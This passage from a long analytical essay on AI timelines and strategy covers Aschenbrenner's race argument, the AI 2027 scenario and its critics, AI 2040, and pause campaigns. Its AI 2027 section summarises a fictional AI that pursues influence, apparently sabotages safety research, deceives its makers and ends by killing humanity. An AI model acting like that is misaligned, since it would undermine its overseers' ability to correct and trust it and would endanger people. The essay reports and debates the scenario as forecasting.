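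One critic complained that Aschenbrenner had dismissed a pause with little more than the phrase "clearly not the way". That is true of *Parting Thoughts*, but in *The Free World Must Prevail* he gave a reason for rejecting a treaty. He argued that arms control could work in the 1980s because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so cheating by building a few more gained little. But if a few months' lead on superintelligence brings total dominance, a country could gain that dominance through a secret crash programme, a problem he called "breakout". He also wrote that the incentives to strike first would be tremendous, but he didn't take the danger of war as a reason to avoid the race.

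The disagreement depends largely on whether a country could catch a cheat in time. Let R be the value to a country of mutual restraint, C the value of an open race, and B the value of cheating without the other side noticing. If the other side notices in time with probability d, and then starts racing too, cheating is a bad bet when

d > (B − R) / (B − C)

This assumes that each side values undetected cheating more than restraint, and restraint more than an open race. With invented values of 90 for undetected cheating, 70 for restraint and 40 for a race, an agreement can hold if each side has more than a 40% chance of catching the other. If restraint is worth only 50, each needs more than an 80% chance. Aschenbrenner thought undetected cheating was worth a great deal and detection would come too late. His critic thought a race was worth very little, because it might end in nuclear war, and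 that surveillance could work.

Aschenbrenner's own forecast gives some support to his critic, because the largest training clusters would need around 100 gigawatts of power, which is difficult to hide. This would help enforce a treaty only before AGI arrives, since a government with the finished system could cheat by running more copies of it in data centres it already has. A treaty would therefore be easiest to enforce when the fewest officials see any need for one. The critic noted that governments drew up and negotiated the Baruch Plan in about a year, but the plan failed, so the example offers little reassurance.

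The two also disagree about how useful a lead would be. One reader of the critique pointed out that Aschenbrenner thought alignment was solvable and expected a few extra months of work on it to make a large difference. If he is right, a two-year lead would be more than enough. Someone who thinks, as Yudkowsky did in 2021, that nobody has a promising approach would expect little from a six-month pause and would want a much longer one. The critic doubted that even a six-month pause would happen, because the American bomb project continued after the German one had failed. A government that has believed for years that its survival depends on being first may find it hard to slow down when it is ahead.

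Some readers still preferred Aschenbrenner's approach. One accepted that he had overstated his case by calling it inevitable, but thought he was more likely than his critic to be right about what to do. Another saw so much political opposition to sensible measures that working with national security officials seemed the only option left. The critic replied that ordinary politics could still produce safety standards, testing and legal duties for companies, and that a national security project would put these at risk.

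### If the rivalry already exists

Critics later charged that Aschenbrenner was creating a race, but his essays already contained an answer. He pointed to evidence that the rivalry already existed. The head of the FBI had said China's hacking operation was larger than those of every other major nation combined, American prosecutors had charged a Chinese national with stealing AI code from Google, and the US government was restricting sales of advanced chips to China. He argued that American labs that ignored this evidence would hand their work to a rival, whether or not anyone called it a race.

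This evidence shows a contest over technology and trade secrets, but not that China was racing to build superintelligence in 2024. Aschenbrenner did not think it was. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he wrote that the Chinese Communist Party "probably isn't fully AGI-pilled yet", meaning that it was not yet fully convinced about AGI, and he called this the "saving grace" for American security. If he was right, he put this advantage at some risk by publishing a widely read essay in which he argued that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate everyone else.

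Aschenbrenner expected China to take AGI seriously anyway as it watched AI automate software engineering and companies reach valuations of $10 trillion. If he was right, *Situational Awareness* may have made little difference to China. Whether it helped the United States in the race depends on how much it sped up security at American labs and how much it sped up China's effort. If it led the labs to tighten security six months sooner and China to begin a serious effort three months sooner, the United States might come out ahead. If it sped up China by a year and the labs not at all, Aschenbrenner harmed the cause he was arguing for. Whether it changed either government's policy is a separate question that depends on evidence from after its publication.

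The point about poor security is much stronger, but Aschenbrenner could have made it without publicly calling for a race or claiming that the free world's survival depended on winning. *Against Aschenbrenner* accepts that better cybersecurity and stronger protection for model weights are useful, and argues that governments can require them through ordinary regulation.

Aschenbrenner would answer that ordinary regulation is too weak. A security expert had told him that even after a private crash programme, China could probably still steal an AGI's weights if it made this its top priority, and that only something like a government project could reduce the chance to single digits. But an openly declared American race for military dominance is one of the more likely things to persuade China to make the theft its top priority, which would then strengthen Aschenbrenner's case for The Project.

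## AI 2027: why the authors published a dated scenario

On 3 April 2025, ten months after Aschenbrenner urged America to win the race to superintelligence, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how such a race could end. It has two endings, and in the one they found more plausible, AI kills almost everyone in 2030. They offered the story as a forecast and did not recommend the race it describes.

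Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the year before because he thought the company was acting recklessly. According to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), he had written detailed internal reports there on how a race for AGI might unfold. He then founded the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, and teamed up with Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. Thomas Larsen, who had done safety research at MIRI and founded an advocacy group, joined them, as did Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who specialised in AI chips. Scott Alexander, the blogger who had compared OpenAI to ExxonMobil, volunteered to rewrite their drafts.

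### The story and its two endings

The story is about OpenBrain, a fictional American company that focuses on building AI to speed up its own research. Kokotajlo and Alexander measure the speedup with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 3 means the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in three weeks without AI. OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and about 50 in September. China steals one of its models in February 2027, leaving OpenBrain with a rival only a few months behind.

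By September OpenBrain has a model, Agent-4, that does AI research better than any person. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks and often could not distinguish honest answers from ones that only looked honest. As a result, Agent-4's goals are to keep doing research and gain influence, and it treats human rules as a hindrance. Researchers grow suspicious when adding random noise to copies of the model makes them better at some safety work, as if the model had been using part of its ability to sabotage that work. The evidence is inconclusive, but somebody leaks it to the New York Times, and the public is furious. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while China is two months behind.

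In the race ending, the committee carries on, and OpenBrain reaches superintelligence by December 2027. OpenBrain's AI builds successors that share the AI's goals. The American and Chinese AIs later arrange what looks like a peace deal between the two countries, but neither AI is loyal to people. In mid-2030, the AI that results from the deal releases biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain switches to a safer way of building AI and gains just enough time to make its systems obey people, though a small group may hold a lot of power afterwards.

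Lifland explained the second ending in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview. The team wanted to show what success might involve, and worried that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were. They tried to write a good outcome for a world in which two or three extra months were not enough to solve alignment, but could not find one in which governments' behaviour seemed realistic, so the ending they published depends on luck. Max Harms praised the scenario in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, but thought that only the race ending was realistic and that the slowdown contained "wildly optimistic miracles".

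### More than a year of drafting

Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024. The team worked through the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. When they got to the stranger parts of 2027, they stopped to play war games and drew ideas from them. About 25 of these exercises informed the scenario. AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes a four-hour version in which 8 to 14 people simulate what happens after an American company has built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. Congressional staff, journalists and researchers from the leading AI companies have all played.

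A draft from December 2024 drew comments from more than 100 people. A climate scientist later suggested on a forum that work meant for such a large audience needed something closer to peer review, partly because frightening scenarios can harm people's mental health. Kokotajlo replied that Gary Marcus, who doubts that AGI is near, had read a draft and liked it, and he thought publishing sceptics' critiques alongside a future scenario would be a good idea.

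Alexander rewrote several drafts of *AI 2027*, including the last. The authors joked that he wrote the fun parts and they wrote the boring ones, and Lifland told AXRP that Alexander was probably a very large contributor to its success. Kokotajlo said the scenario differed from science fiction because its events were the team's best guess, not chosen to entertain or to prove a point. That is a fair description of the events, but Alexander wrote the prose to hold people's attention. Readers convinced by the scenario may have trouble telling how much the research persuaded them and how much the storytelling did.

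### Why they gave dates

The authors wanted a wide audience. Lifland said that a scenario feels more real than an abstract argument and is more likely to be read to the end. The team also thought that giving dates would improve their own thinking.

Writing down events month by month forces an author to consider things that a general argument can skip. In one war game, players asked their very capable AIs to build reliable lie detectors. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that nobody on the team had been thinking about this, and that it changed everything in the game. The American and Chinese leaders could test each other's officials every day for cheating on a treaty, which made a treaty more feasible. The president also used the lie detectors to check the loyalty of his own people, and the results led to a coup and a countercoup. While writing an earlier private scenario at OpenAI, Kokotajlo had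 realised that companies a few months behind the leader would suddenly have a reason to demand safety regulation.

Dates also help people find where they disagree. Two people who each write a scenario can look for the first point where the scenarios diverge. Steve Newman, a writer on AI, did something similar with the forecast behind *AI 2027*, in which AI compresses about a hundred years of human research into roughly one. He objected that any single step AI could not speed up would hold back everything else. For example, if 5% of the work must still take as long as before, the whole process can never go more than 20 times faster. Kokotajlo and Alexander endorsed a reply from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who said that an AI better than the best human researchers could do every task they did. Greenblatt agreed that a shortage of computing power for experiments might still be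 a serious bottleneck. That narrowed the question to how much more a brilliant researcher can learn from the same number of chips.

Finally, other people can check a dated forecast. Kokotajlo said that many experts avoid writing scenarios because nobody can later criticise them for what they never wrote down. The team offered $100 to anyone who found an error and at least $250 to anyone who changed the team's mind about an important forecast, and they invited sceptics to bet. One sceptic bet them $100 that AI would not reach their superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. Another, Jan Kulveit, will pay them $800 if *AI 2027* proves as accurate as Kokotajlo's 2021 story by April 2028, and will collect $100 if it does not. The bet favours the team if they think the new scenario has better than a one in nine chance of matching the old one. In their announcement, the team disagreed with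 Kokotajlo about this and called the bet practically a gift to Kulveit.

The bets have named judges and deadlines, which partly answers a complaint from the host of the Reboot podcast. She expected the scenario's authors to respond to a missed date by saying that the general trend was still right. Her complaint still applies to most of the scenario's claims, which have no judge.

Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to check but less likely to come true as written. Kokotajlo accepted that AI 2027 was extremely unlikely to happen exactly as described. Lifland recalled that the team gave the hypothesis they chose for the AI's goals perhaps a 10% or 20% chance, because any specific goal was unlikely. Kokotajlo hoped other people would write competing scenarios, so that readers would see a range of possible futures and be less inclined to treat one as certain. The team offered $2,500 for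 a good one. By mid-2025 about 15 people had entered, mostly with poor entries, so most readers saw a single detailed scenario that branched near the end. In 2026 Lifland was still disappointed by how little good work had built on AI 2027.

Kokotajlo and Alexander reported almost a million visitors to the AI 2027 website in the first few weeks, and 166,000 views of an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The visitor count does not measure how many people finished the scenario. Rodriguez and Cox later wrote that millions had read it, including the American vice president, JD Vance. The response was around the 90th percentile of what Lifland had expected.

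### A title year that was not the median

Many of those visitors took the title to mean that the authors expected AGI in 2027. Kokotajlo and Alexander explained in a footnote to the opening lines that the scenario showed something like their mode, the single most likely year. Their medians, the years by which they thought AGI was 50% likely to have arrived, were somewhat later.

The most likely year and the median year can easily differ when a forecast has a long tail. Suppose someone gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the other 48% over later years or never. 2027 is the most likely year, but the cumulative probability does not pass 50% until 2029. This person could honestly write a story in which AGI arrives in 2027 while giving it only a 25% chance of arriving by the end of that year.

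The authors had an example of why their own forecasts had this shape. A writer called Yitzi had published an alternative scenario in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest together delayed the intelligence explosion into the next decade. The authors replied that each shock might have a 30% chance. Each is then more likely not to happen, so a story made of the likeliest events leaves out all three. But if the shocks are independent, the chance that none of them happens is

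0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343

or about 34%. At least one shock is therefore likely, with a probability of about 66%, and so is some delay if any of them would slow AI down.

The shocks are probably not independent, since a war over Taiwan would very likely crash the stock market. If all three always happened together, the chance of avoiding them would be 70%, and delay would be unlikely after all. The authors' conclusion still holds if the shocks are moderately correlated, and the authors also had other possible shocks in mind.

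Lifland made a similar point about surprises in general. If something very strange has a 3% chance of happening each month, the best guess for any given month is that it won't. But over the 30 months from mid-2025 to the end of 2027, the chance of at least one such event is about 60%. He thought *AI 2027* probably included too few of them, though critics would have criticized any he added. The scenario roughly describes what would happen if nothing interrupted the AI companies, so its date is early.

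AI 2027 also kept its date partly because, according to Lifland, moving the story by a year or two would have taken a great deal of rewriting. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was around 2027 when the project began but had slipped to 2028 by publication. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, an earlier milestone than AGI, was 2030.

In November 2025 the authors added a note near the top of the website saying that they did not know exactly when AGI would arrive and that 2027 had been their modal year. Lifland discussed the title's drawbacks more fully on AXRP in 2026. He thought the name was one reason more people had focused on the date than the team had expected. Some fixated on 2027 exactly, or were annoyed to learn that it was not the median. Journalists also attributed Lifland's forecasts to Kokotajlo, even though the label beside the graphs gave the right name. But Lifland believed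 that many readers had moved in the right direction by accepting that AGI could come quickly, which was much of the team's message.

The benefit of the dated title is hard to measure, because nobody knows how many people would have read the same story under a vaguer one. The harm was easier to foresee, because far more people read a title than a footnote, and at the end of 2027 readers who took the title literally will either believe the authors or dismiss them. The authors could have kept the name and avoided some of the confusion by putting the November note on the page in April.

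### The self-fulfilling prophecy criticism

Saffron Huang, who works on the effects of AI on society, read *AI 2027* and thought a great deal of work had gone into something of little use to most people. She posted her criticism online and expanded on it in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*. In her view, trying to predict AI accurately is counterproductive because forecasters can change what happens in the world they describe. *AI 2027* advertised its authors' forecasting records and told a smooth story in which one event led to the next. She thought this would make the outcome seem inevitable, especially to people who had not thought much about AI.

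Huang wanted to know where people could intervene. A small committee's vote decides how the story ends, so it gives almost everyone else no role. A friend of hers who worked in AI safety had found the scenario depressing and discouraging. Huang also thought the authors sent mixed signals by asking readers to take their research seriously while saying that they weren't attached to this particular scenario. She asked why they would focus people's attention on one possibility when the uncertainty was so wide.

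She gave venture capital as an example of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Investors put money into a product because it is fashionable, and the product wins its market because of the money. Her host added an example from national security. Officials who assume that a rival wants to escalate will interpret whatever it does as proof, then respond in ways that cause the escalation.

Kokotajlo and Alexander had anticipated the charge in a footnote, writing that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of making the prediction come true, and that they were "emphatically" not doing this. Jasmine Sun also doubted that they were engaged in wish fulfilment, since they presumably did not want everyone to die. There is little reason to question their sincerity, but the footnote covers only their intentions. Huang was talking about effects, which could include a panic they did not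 want.

In *se gyges response to ai 2027*, a LessWrong dispute over the footnote, a defender pointed out that Kokotajlo had left OpenAI over safety. The critic answered that leaving showed he seriously disagreed with the company on at least one subject, but that he might still share its other assumptions about what AI would soon be able to do, and so could spread its view of the future even while sincerely opposing it.

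Huang's argument is incomplete, because some forecasts prevent what they predict. A rumour that a bank will fail can ruin it by making depositors withdraw their money, whereas a flood warning saves people by getting them to leave. *AI 2027* could have either effect. It gives an executive a reason to hurry if he or she is persuaded that a lead of a few months will decide everything, but it gives a reason to stop to anyone persuaded that both leading AIs may turn against their makers. The authors hoped for the second response, but they could not control which part of the story each reader would believe.

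In a public exchange with Huang, Kokotajlo said the team did not want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and did not expect to influence events much. They planned to publish recommendations later, which he thought would make more sense to people who already understood where AI was heading by default. He also assumed there were "no adults in the room", and so preferred a broad public conversation to a few powerful people using their influence behind the scenes. Huang found this reasonable but thought he probably underrated his own influence. She asked why the team had not waited to publish the forecast and the recommendations together.

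Sun also suggested that the story might come true because AI companies train their models on text from the internet, and a model trained on *AI 2027* might learn that AIs take over. Kokotajlo replied that if a few frightening stories could make a system dangerous, nobody should trust it even after the company had deleted them. He compared it to finding raccoons in the machinery of a moon rocket, where you should take the raccoons out but still shouldn't get on the rocket. This shows that the stories would not be the main problem, though they might still do harm, and he agreed that companies ought to remove them.

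### Kokotajlo's answer to the race criticism

Kokotajlo took one criticism much more seriously, and told jasmi.news that it kept him up at night a bit. He was worried that AI companies would put *AI 2027* in their presentations to investors, raise more money and go faster. He also expected them to cite it when they cut corners on safety, by pointing to China or another company that cared less.

He gave two reasons for publishing anyway. First, he did not think the scenario would make much difference to the companies' fundraising or behaviour, because they would only be using it as an excuse for what they already wanted to do and would find other excuses without it. Second, he thought the benefits were well worth the risk, because people needed to know where they were headed and might then steer away from it. He said it would feel silly to tell everyone that their bus was heading for a cliff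 but that they mustn't talk about it in case the driver accelerated, when the best hope was to get the driver to brake.

He was right that the companies had other excuses, since a chief executive who wanted to justify hurrying could already quote Altman or Aschenbrenner. But sceptical investors may trust a critic who left OpenAI in protest more than they trust its chief executive, so *AI 2027* could be more useful in a sales presentation than anything OpenAI wrote about itself.

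Kokotajlo's two reasons are also in some tension, since a scenario too weak to change what companies do might not change what anyone else does either. He can answer that the companies had already made up their minds and the public had not. Governments are a harder case, because many officials were also undecided and, as Campos had warned, might decide to race.

AI 2027 shows how its authors expected governments to respond. When the White House grasps what is happening in August 2027, officials consider an arms control treaty but prefer to increase America's lead. Chinese diplomats propose talks without success. At that point, hardly anyone outside the government and the company knows how capable the AI is. After the leak in October, Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and the government sets up the committee that could vote to slow down. Stopping becomes a real option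 only after the public finds out, which fits Kokotajlo's preference for telling everyone. Yet in the ending the authors thought more plausible, the committee hears the warning and votes to continue.

Whether the bus comparison justifies the risk depends on how bad things would be if nobody gave a warning. Let b be the chance that a warning leads to a slowdown and B the reduction in risk that the slowdown would bring. Let a be the chance that the warning speeds up the race instead and A the risk that this would add. The warning is worth giving if

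b × B > a × A

Suppose a pessimist puts the chance of catastrophe at 80%, and thinks a slowdown would lower it by 40 percentage points while a faster race would raise it by 5. The warning is then worth giving unless it is at least eight times as likely to speed up the race as to slow it down. An optimist might put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and think a faster race would raise it by 10 points. Even a slowdown that removed all the risk would lower it by only 5 points, so the optimist should give the warning only if it is more than twice as likely to slow the race as to speed it up.

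These numbers are invented, but they show why Kokotajlo found the choice so easy. If the bus is almost certain to go over the cliff, speeding it up does little further harm. People who think the road is probably safe have more to lose from alarming the driver, and they can understand Kokotajlo's argument and still reject his conclusion.

The comparison also leaves out competition. The bus has one driver, who will die with the passengers and so has every reason to stop once he sees the cliff. *AI 2027* describes at least two competitors, each of which believes that if it slows down, the other will get ahead and control what comes next. Convincing one of them that the danger is real may not be enough, because it also needs some way of knowing that the other has slowed down.

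### A plan to go with the forecast

Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues tried to provide that in July 2026 with a second scenario, *AI 2040*, which they called "Plan A" because it was a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. As with *AI 2027*, the year in the title is not the authors' median forecast, but this time it is the year they hope for.

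Axios' *First look* reported that the authors wanted an international deal among all the major powers, with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Under the plan's limits, companies in several countries would keep developing AI, slowly and in the open, for perhaps a decade, though Semafor described the plan as a temporary pause in frontier research. Kokotajlo told Semafor that he and his colleagues were "not exactly de-growthers" and wanted people to enjoy the abundance AI could bring.

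The plan in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* reverses the advice of Yudkowsky and Aschenbrenner, who both wanted AI companies to keep their methods secret. Under the plan, all AI research becomes public and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be open about everything except the weights of their models, so that outsiders could check their work. Secrecy protects a leader's advantage in a race, but this deal is meant to keep anyone from having a decisive advantage. Publishing the same research without an enforced slowdown would help everyone go faster.

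The plan answers Huang's question about what the authors wanted instead, but it came 15 months after the forecast. Many people who had read *AI 2027* by then had seen its predictions without a remedy. The original website had promised recommendations in later work and linked to an op-ed as a preview. Waiting for the full plan would have meant losing more than a year of public discussion, but the team could have ended the story with a short list of proposals, like the four specific ones for transparency that Kokotajlo and Dean Ball had published in 2024.

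It is much less clear that anyone will adopt the plan. While writing *AI 2027*, the authors tried to write a good ending with a long slowdown and realistic governments, but could not. Before the new scenario came out, Lifland told AXRP that it would show the American government acting as the team hoped it would. The team could describe a safer outcome once it no longer had to predict what governments would do, but this did not make that outcome more likely. Kokotajlo accepted that his audience would probably not listen, but told Axios that it was still good to recommend what would actually be good.

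He expects that an American president will one day panic about AI, and hopes that ideas like Plan A will be part of the public debate by then, tportal reported in *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*. But in *AI 2027*, American officials begin to consider a treaty only in August 2027, four months before superintelligence arrives. A real president who panics that late will have very little time to negotiate one.

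## Short timelines in campaigns to pause AI

Kokotajlo and his colleagues published a date before they published a plan. Campaigners for a pause, meaning a halt or enforced limit on the development of more capable AI, had a plan from the beginning but mostly chose not to attach a date to it. Nearly all of the best-known appeals from 2023 to 2026 present the danger as urgent, but hardly any give a year for AGI or superintelligence.

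This is a little surprising, because a near date is useful to a campaigner. It gives a legislator a reason to deal with AI now instead of after the next election. A government that postpones the question for four years loses little if AGI is 40 years away, but if AGI is three years away, it has in effect let the companies decide. Some people will also give up their weekends to campaign against a danger to themselves but not against one to their grandchildren. The campaign group ControlAI relies on this contrast in *What is AI Extinction Risk?*, which says that before ChatGPT most experts saw superintelligence as a problem for future generations, and that many now think it could arrive "within just a few years unless we act soon".

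### What the appeals asked for

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the first appeal to reach a mass audience, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It did not give a date by which AGI might arrive. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio were among the more than 30,000 people who had signed it by September. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to stop all AI research or withdraw products already on the market. Some critics called the letter hype, and the companies kept training new models.

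Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign the call for a six-month pause. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for TIME, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that six months was better than nothing but far too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries, and a ceiling on computing power that would fall as algorithms improved. He also wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He pointed out that AI had taken more than 60 years to get from first idea to current abilities, and guessed that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. He didn't base the length of the moratorium on when AGI would arrive.

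On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement, quoted in part in The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025): "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It contained no particular policy proposal. Dario Amodei signed it, as did people from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. People could sign it whether they expected AGI in 2027 or 2060, and even if they were building it.

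PauseAI, a volunteer network that began protesting outside OpenAI that same month, wants a treaty. According to its *FAQ*, the treaty would leave almost all existing AI legal but ban general AI systems more powerful than today's until people know how to build provably safe ones and have them under democratic control.

Stop AI, founded in 2024, wants a permanent ban and the destruction of every general-purpose model at least as capable as GPT-4. It hopes to get 3.5% of the population to protest peacefully, and in the meantime its members have blocked OpenAI's doors. Its proposal would eventually phase out any neural network trained with more than 10¹² operations, which an ordinary laptop can do in a few seconds. The group seems to have confused total operations with operations per second, since it compares the limit to IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 on a machine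 that did 80 trillion operations a second.

One of its co-founders, Guido Reichstadter, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office on 1 September 2025. In a statement posted on LessWrong as *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, he told the company to stop immediately and do everything in its power to end the race. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began a second strike outside Google DeepMind in London with a narrower demand. In *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*, he asked Demis Hassabis to state publicly that DeepMind would halt frontier development if all the other major companies agreed to do the same.

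Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that September. A month later the Future of Life Institute launched a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, "not lifted before" there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and strong public support for building it. The signatories included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) includes the statement's full text.

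Employees of the AI companies made the mildest request. In July 2026, 1,224 of them signed "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger thezvi reprinted in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and Dean Ball, who had moved to OpenAI since writing about transparency with Kokotajlo. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) counted 267 anonymous signatories among the first 1,134. Still, more than a thousand lab employees had signed this weaker text, when a DeepMind researcher had once said it would be a shock if more than 50 called publicly for a shutdown.

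### What they said about time

| Appeal | Words about time | Year for AGI or superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter, March 2023 | "immediately pause for at least 6 months" | None |
| Yudkowsky in TIME, March 2023 | "We are not going to bridge that gap in six months" | None |
| Center for AI Safety statement, May 2023 | None | None |
| PauseAI, questions and answers | "It might take months, it might take decades" | None |
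| Stop AI (2025), press release, July | "The danger might well be imminent" | Cites Altman on AGI in 2025 |
| Reichstadter's statement, September 2025 | "rapidly driving us to a point of no return" | None |
| Online supplement to the Yudkowsky and Soares book | "Maybe it'll take another ten years. Or maybe a breakthrough will come tomorrow" | Declines to give one |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | "not lifted before" two conditions hold | None |
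| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | companies "could be close to automating AI research" | None |

Timelines do appear in what campaigners and signatories say about these texts. The press release for the October 2025 statement says that leading experts think superintelligence is less than ten years away. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, explaining why he had signed "Pacing the Frontier", wrote that many experts consider an intelligence explosion plausible within two years. Such comments give the campaigns some of the urgency of a date without requiring hundreds of people to agree on one.

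Stronger wording loses signatories. Soares went through "Pacing the Frontier" clause by clause and complained of "softpedaling". He wanted the employees to say that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control. thezvi agreed with him on the substance but thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatories. Naming a year for AGI's arrival would surely have lost more, since people who agree that AI is dangerous can differ by decades about when AGI will arrive.

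Yudkowsky and Soares didn't need to hold a coalition together, and they refused to predict when AGI would arrive because they think nobody can know. Their online supplement, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, distinguishes easy predictions from hard ones, such as timing. When Szilard warned the American government about nuclear weapons, he couldn't have said that the first would be ready to test in six years. The supplement also cites forecasts from users of the site Metaculus, who in 2021 expected the first truly general AI in 2049. Their forecast moved to 2037 in 2022 and to 2033 in 2023.

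MIRI does give a loose timeline, which is more than its leaders would commit to in 2017. *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* says that MIRI's researchers would not be surprised by superintelligence in two or five years, but would be surprised if it were still more than twenty years away.

Politicians have followed the same pattern. In a September 2026 letter published online by the New York State Assembly (2026), the legislators behind three state AI safety laws asked the labs to work together "given the urgency", but they gave no year either. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would pause advanced AI until a federal regulator is running and has set clear rules. The bill hardly depends on a forecast, because it defines superintelligence to include AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, which is closer to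 what most people call AGI. On the day Sanders announced it, OpenAI released a model that its president said could qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

### Campaigners who had heard enough about dates

In April 2025, soon after *AI 2027* prompted widespread discussion of timelines, the leader of PauseAI US told the Effective Altruism Forum that such discussion was mostly a waste of effort. She thought it had been clear for at least two years that the risk was too high and too close, and that the job since then was to work on solutions. Her solution was an indefinite pause on frontier models. She thought a strategy that has to change whenever a forecast changes is too fragile to be worth much. She suspected that people enjoy discussing timelines because it feels like a game with a right answer.

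Her best example was people who drop a good project because it won't reach its peak until 2029 and then spend months looking for a faster and worse one. They are treating the median year as a deadline, when there is an even chance that AGI comes later. What matters is the sum over all years

V = Σ S(t) × v(t)

where v(t) is the good a project does in year t, and S(t) is the probability that AGI has not arrived by then. Suppose S falls from 90% in 2026 to 70%, 50%, 40% and finally 35% in 2030, so that the median is 2028. A quick project that does one unit of good every year is worth 2.85. A slow one that does nothing until 2029 and then four units a year is worth 3.0, even though all its work comes after the median.

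The same calculation shows why she can't dismiss timelines altogether. If S were 20% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, the slow project would be worth only 1.2, and nobody can choose between the two projects without some idea of S. One reply made roughly this point. It agreed that people plan too much around a median year, but denied that campaigners already know what to do, and said that narrower error bars would improve many decisions.

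The larger disagreement was about persuasion. The leader of PauseAI US thought that forecasts cause panic and invite people to quibble over the forecast rather than face the evidence. Her critic answered that most people, including many who may make the most important decisions, have not absorbed that drastic change could come within a decade, and that evidence-based forecasts had already caught the attention of governments otherwise busy with other problems. The critic also argued that specific forecasts could help people who vaguely feel that AGI is inevitable and that nothing can be done, and that precision can calm people because careful modelling sometimes produces later dates than the rumours at San Francisco parties.

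ControlAI's *Extinction from AI* supports the critic's description of the audience, describing politicians as largely neither aware of superintelligence nor planning for it. But an official in that position mainly needs to learn that AGI might come within a few years, and a median forecast of 2029 rather than 2032 adds little. Precision matters more once the official is persuaded and has to choose between a treaty, which takes years, and faster emergency powers.

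Anecdotes also suggest that people can be persuaded to worry about AI without being told when AGI might arrive. Yudkowsky wrote that outsiders who hear about extinction risk for the first time often respond that maybe nobody should build AGI. A forum user sent his article, which gives no date, to four friends outside the field. One thought it made sense to slow AI drastically, and another wanted safeguards but found the article overwrought. When the San Francisco Standard met Reichstadter, he was with a 71-year-old activist who had been worried about AI for about three months. She called it a horrible threat and talked about jobs, privacy and the environmental effects of data centres.

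### Which pauses need a near date

An immediate, short pause is hard to defend without short timelines. Six months adds 25% to the preparation time if AGI is two years away, but less than 2% if it is thirty years away. A supporter of the 2023 letter who expected AGI in the 2050s would have needed another reason to sign, such as the harm existing systems were doing or the wish to show that companies could stop at all.

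Conditional prohibitions hold up much better if timelines are long. If superintelligence is forty years off, a ban on building it would restrict almost no one for most of that time, because nobody could build it anyway. The ban would start to matter only when a company got close, and governments don't have to guess when that will be. Trazzi's request to DeepMind was also conditional, since Hassabis would have had to stop only if everyone else did. "Pacing the Frontier" is a more modest request still. Ball wrote that he did not know whether or when slowing down might be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan for how. Someone with long timelines can accept that, because it makes sense to prepare for an emergency even if it may be far off or never happen.

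An immediate, open-ended halt to frontier training would delay useful products and research from the first day, so its supporters have to explain why it can't start later. PauseAI argues for acting on "the small chance that we could be months away". Stop AI argues that misjudging timelines is tolerable if they turn out to be long, but not if they turn out to be short.

Expected values show how far this gets them. Suppose there is a 1% chance that dangerous AI arrives next year, and that a pause would cut the chance of extinction in that case by 20 percentage points. The pause then prevents extinction with probability

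0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002

or 1 in 500, which for 8 billion people is 16 million lives in expectation. Many people would accept a year without new models for that. The trouble is that the argument barely weakens as the danger recedes. With a 0.01% chance the figure is still 160,000 lives, and on that basis campaigners could have demanded a halt well before anyone had heard of ChatGPT. The asymmetry also leaves out whatever the pause costs, including medicines that come later.

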